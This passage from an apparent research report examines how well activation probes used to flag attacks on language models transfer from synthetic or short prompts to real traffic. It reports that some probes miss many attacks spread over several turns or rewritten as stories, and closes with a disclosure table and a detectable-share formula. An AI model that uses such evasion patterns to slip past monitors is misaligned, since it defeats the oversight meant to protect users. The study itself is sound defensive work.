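| Gives some tokens more weight, using learned attention | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Takes the highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% |

Averaging over tokens fails because a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets only 1/9,000 of the weight in the score. The windowed probe avoids this without training on long examples. So when a finding fails to transfer, the cause may be how the tool combines tokens, even if the model represents the request in much the same way.

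No method did best on every kind of shift. The windowed probe passed the test on long prompts but missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. Other probes caught nearly all the long attacks only by raising far too many false alarms, in one case on 82% of long, harmless coding prompts.

The harmless data included random user traffic with personal information removed. The researchers trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another, which is close to leaving out a stratum. The windowed probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts. Experts or models wrote the attacks, so the study measures false alarms on real traffic much better than it measures missed attacks. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

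Other studies suggest that invented prompts can make probes seem to transfer more easily than they do. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others. With conversations written by a language model, the AUC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following. With samples from existing datasets, it was 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues also trained probes on synthetic text and tested them on outside datasets meant to resemble real use. Their best probe ranked conversations well overall, but detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of the other conversations. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved performance noticeably, so even a few accessible logs can help.

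Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a test on real messages to a Japanese company's AI agent. The developers trained probes on synthetic data to find names, addresses and other personal details. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features generalized considerably better to production messages than probes on raw activations. Fomin found the reverse on Llama, where raw activations gave an AUC of 0.912 on held-out datasets and features gave 0.838. Features did better on Gemma. These results come from different tasks and don't support a general rule that findings based on features transfer better.

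### What to disclose

Readers can judge a diagnosis only if they know how the prompts reached the investigators. For the travel investigation, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | One month of logs, covering 75% of chat-app conversations and 12.5% of partner conversations |
| Sources of flags | Automated checks of random and targeted draws, with user reports kept separate |
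| Inclusion probabilities | About 2.2% for chat-app failures and 20% for partner failures, unknown for user reports |
| Exclusions | Opt-outs, deletions and contract limits before the draw, then every prompt lost in replay or tracing, by stratum and reason |
| Repeated sources | The number of users and system prompts behind the failures |
| Checks | Results for random halves, each omitted source, each pair of strata and fresh logs |
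| Smallest detectable share | 14% of the failures in each stratum |

The last figure comes from the earlier formula for a 95% chance of at least one example, solved for the mechanism's share with $n$ usable failures:

$$p_{\min}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

A mechanism must cause 14% of a stratum's failures to be 95% likely to appear at least once in a sample of 20. In the travel developer's sampling frame, that is 12.5% of all failures for a mechanism found only in the chat app, but 1.4% for one found only in partner apps, because the investigators sampled partner failures much more heavily. To be 95% likely to account for at least ten of the 20, a mechanism would have to cause about 65% of the stratum's failures.

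Investigators should calculate the smallest detectable share from the number of prompts that remained usable after replay and tracing. If only five of the 20 partner failures were usable, that share would rise to 45%, assuming the losses were unrelated to the mechanism. No such figure can be calculated for a hand-picked set, and the report should say so.
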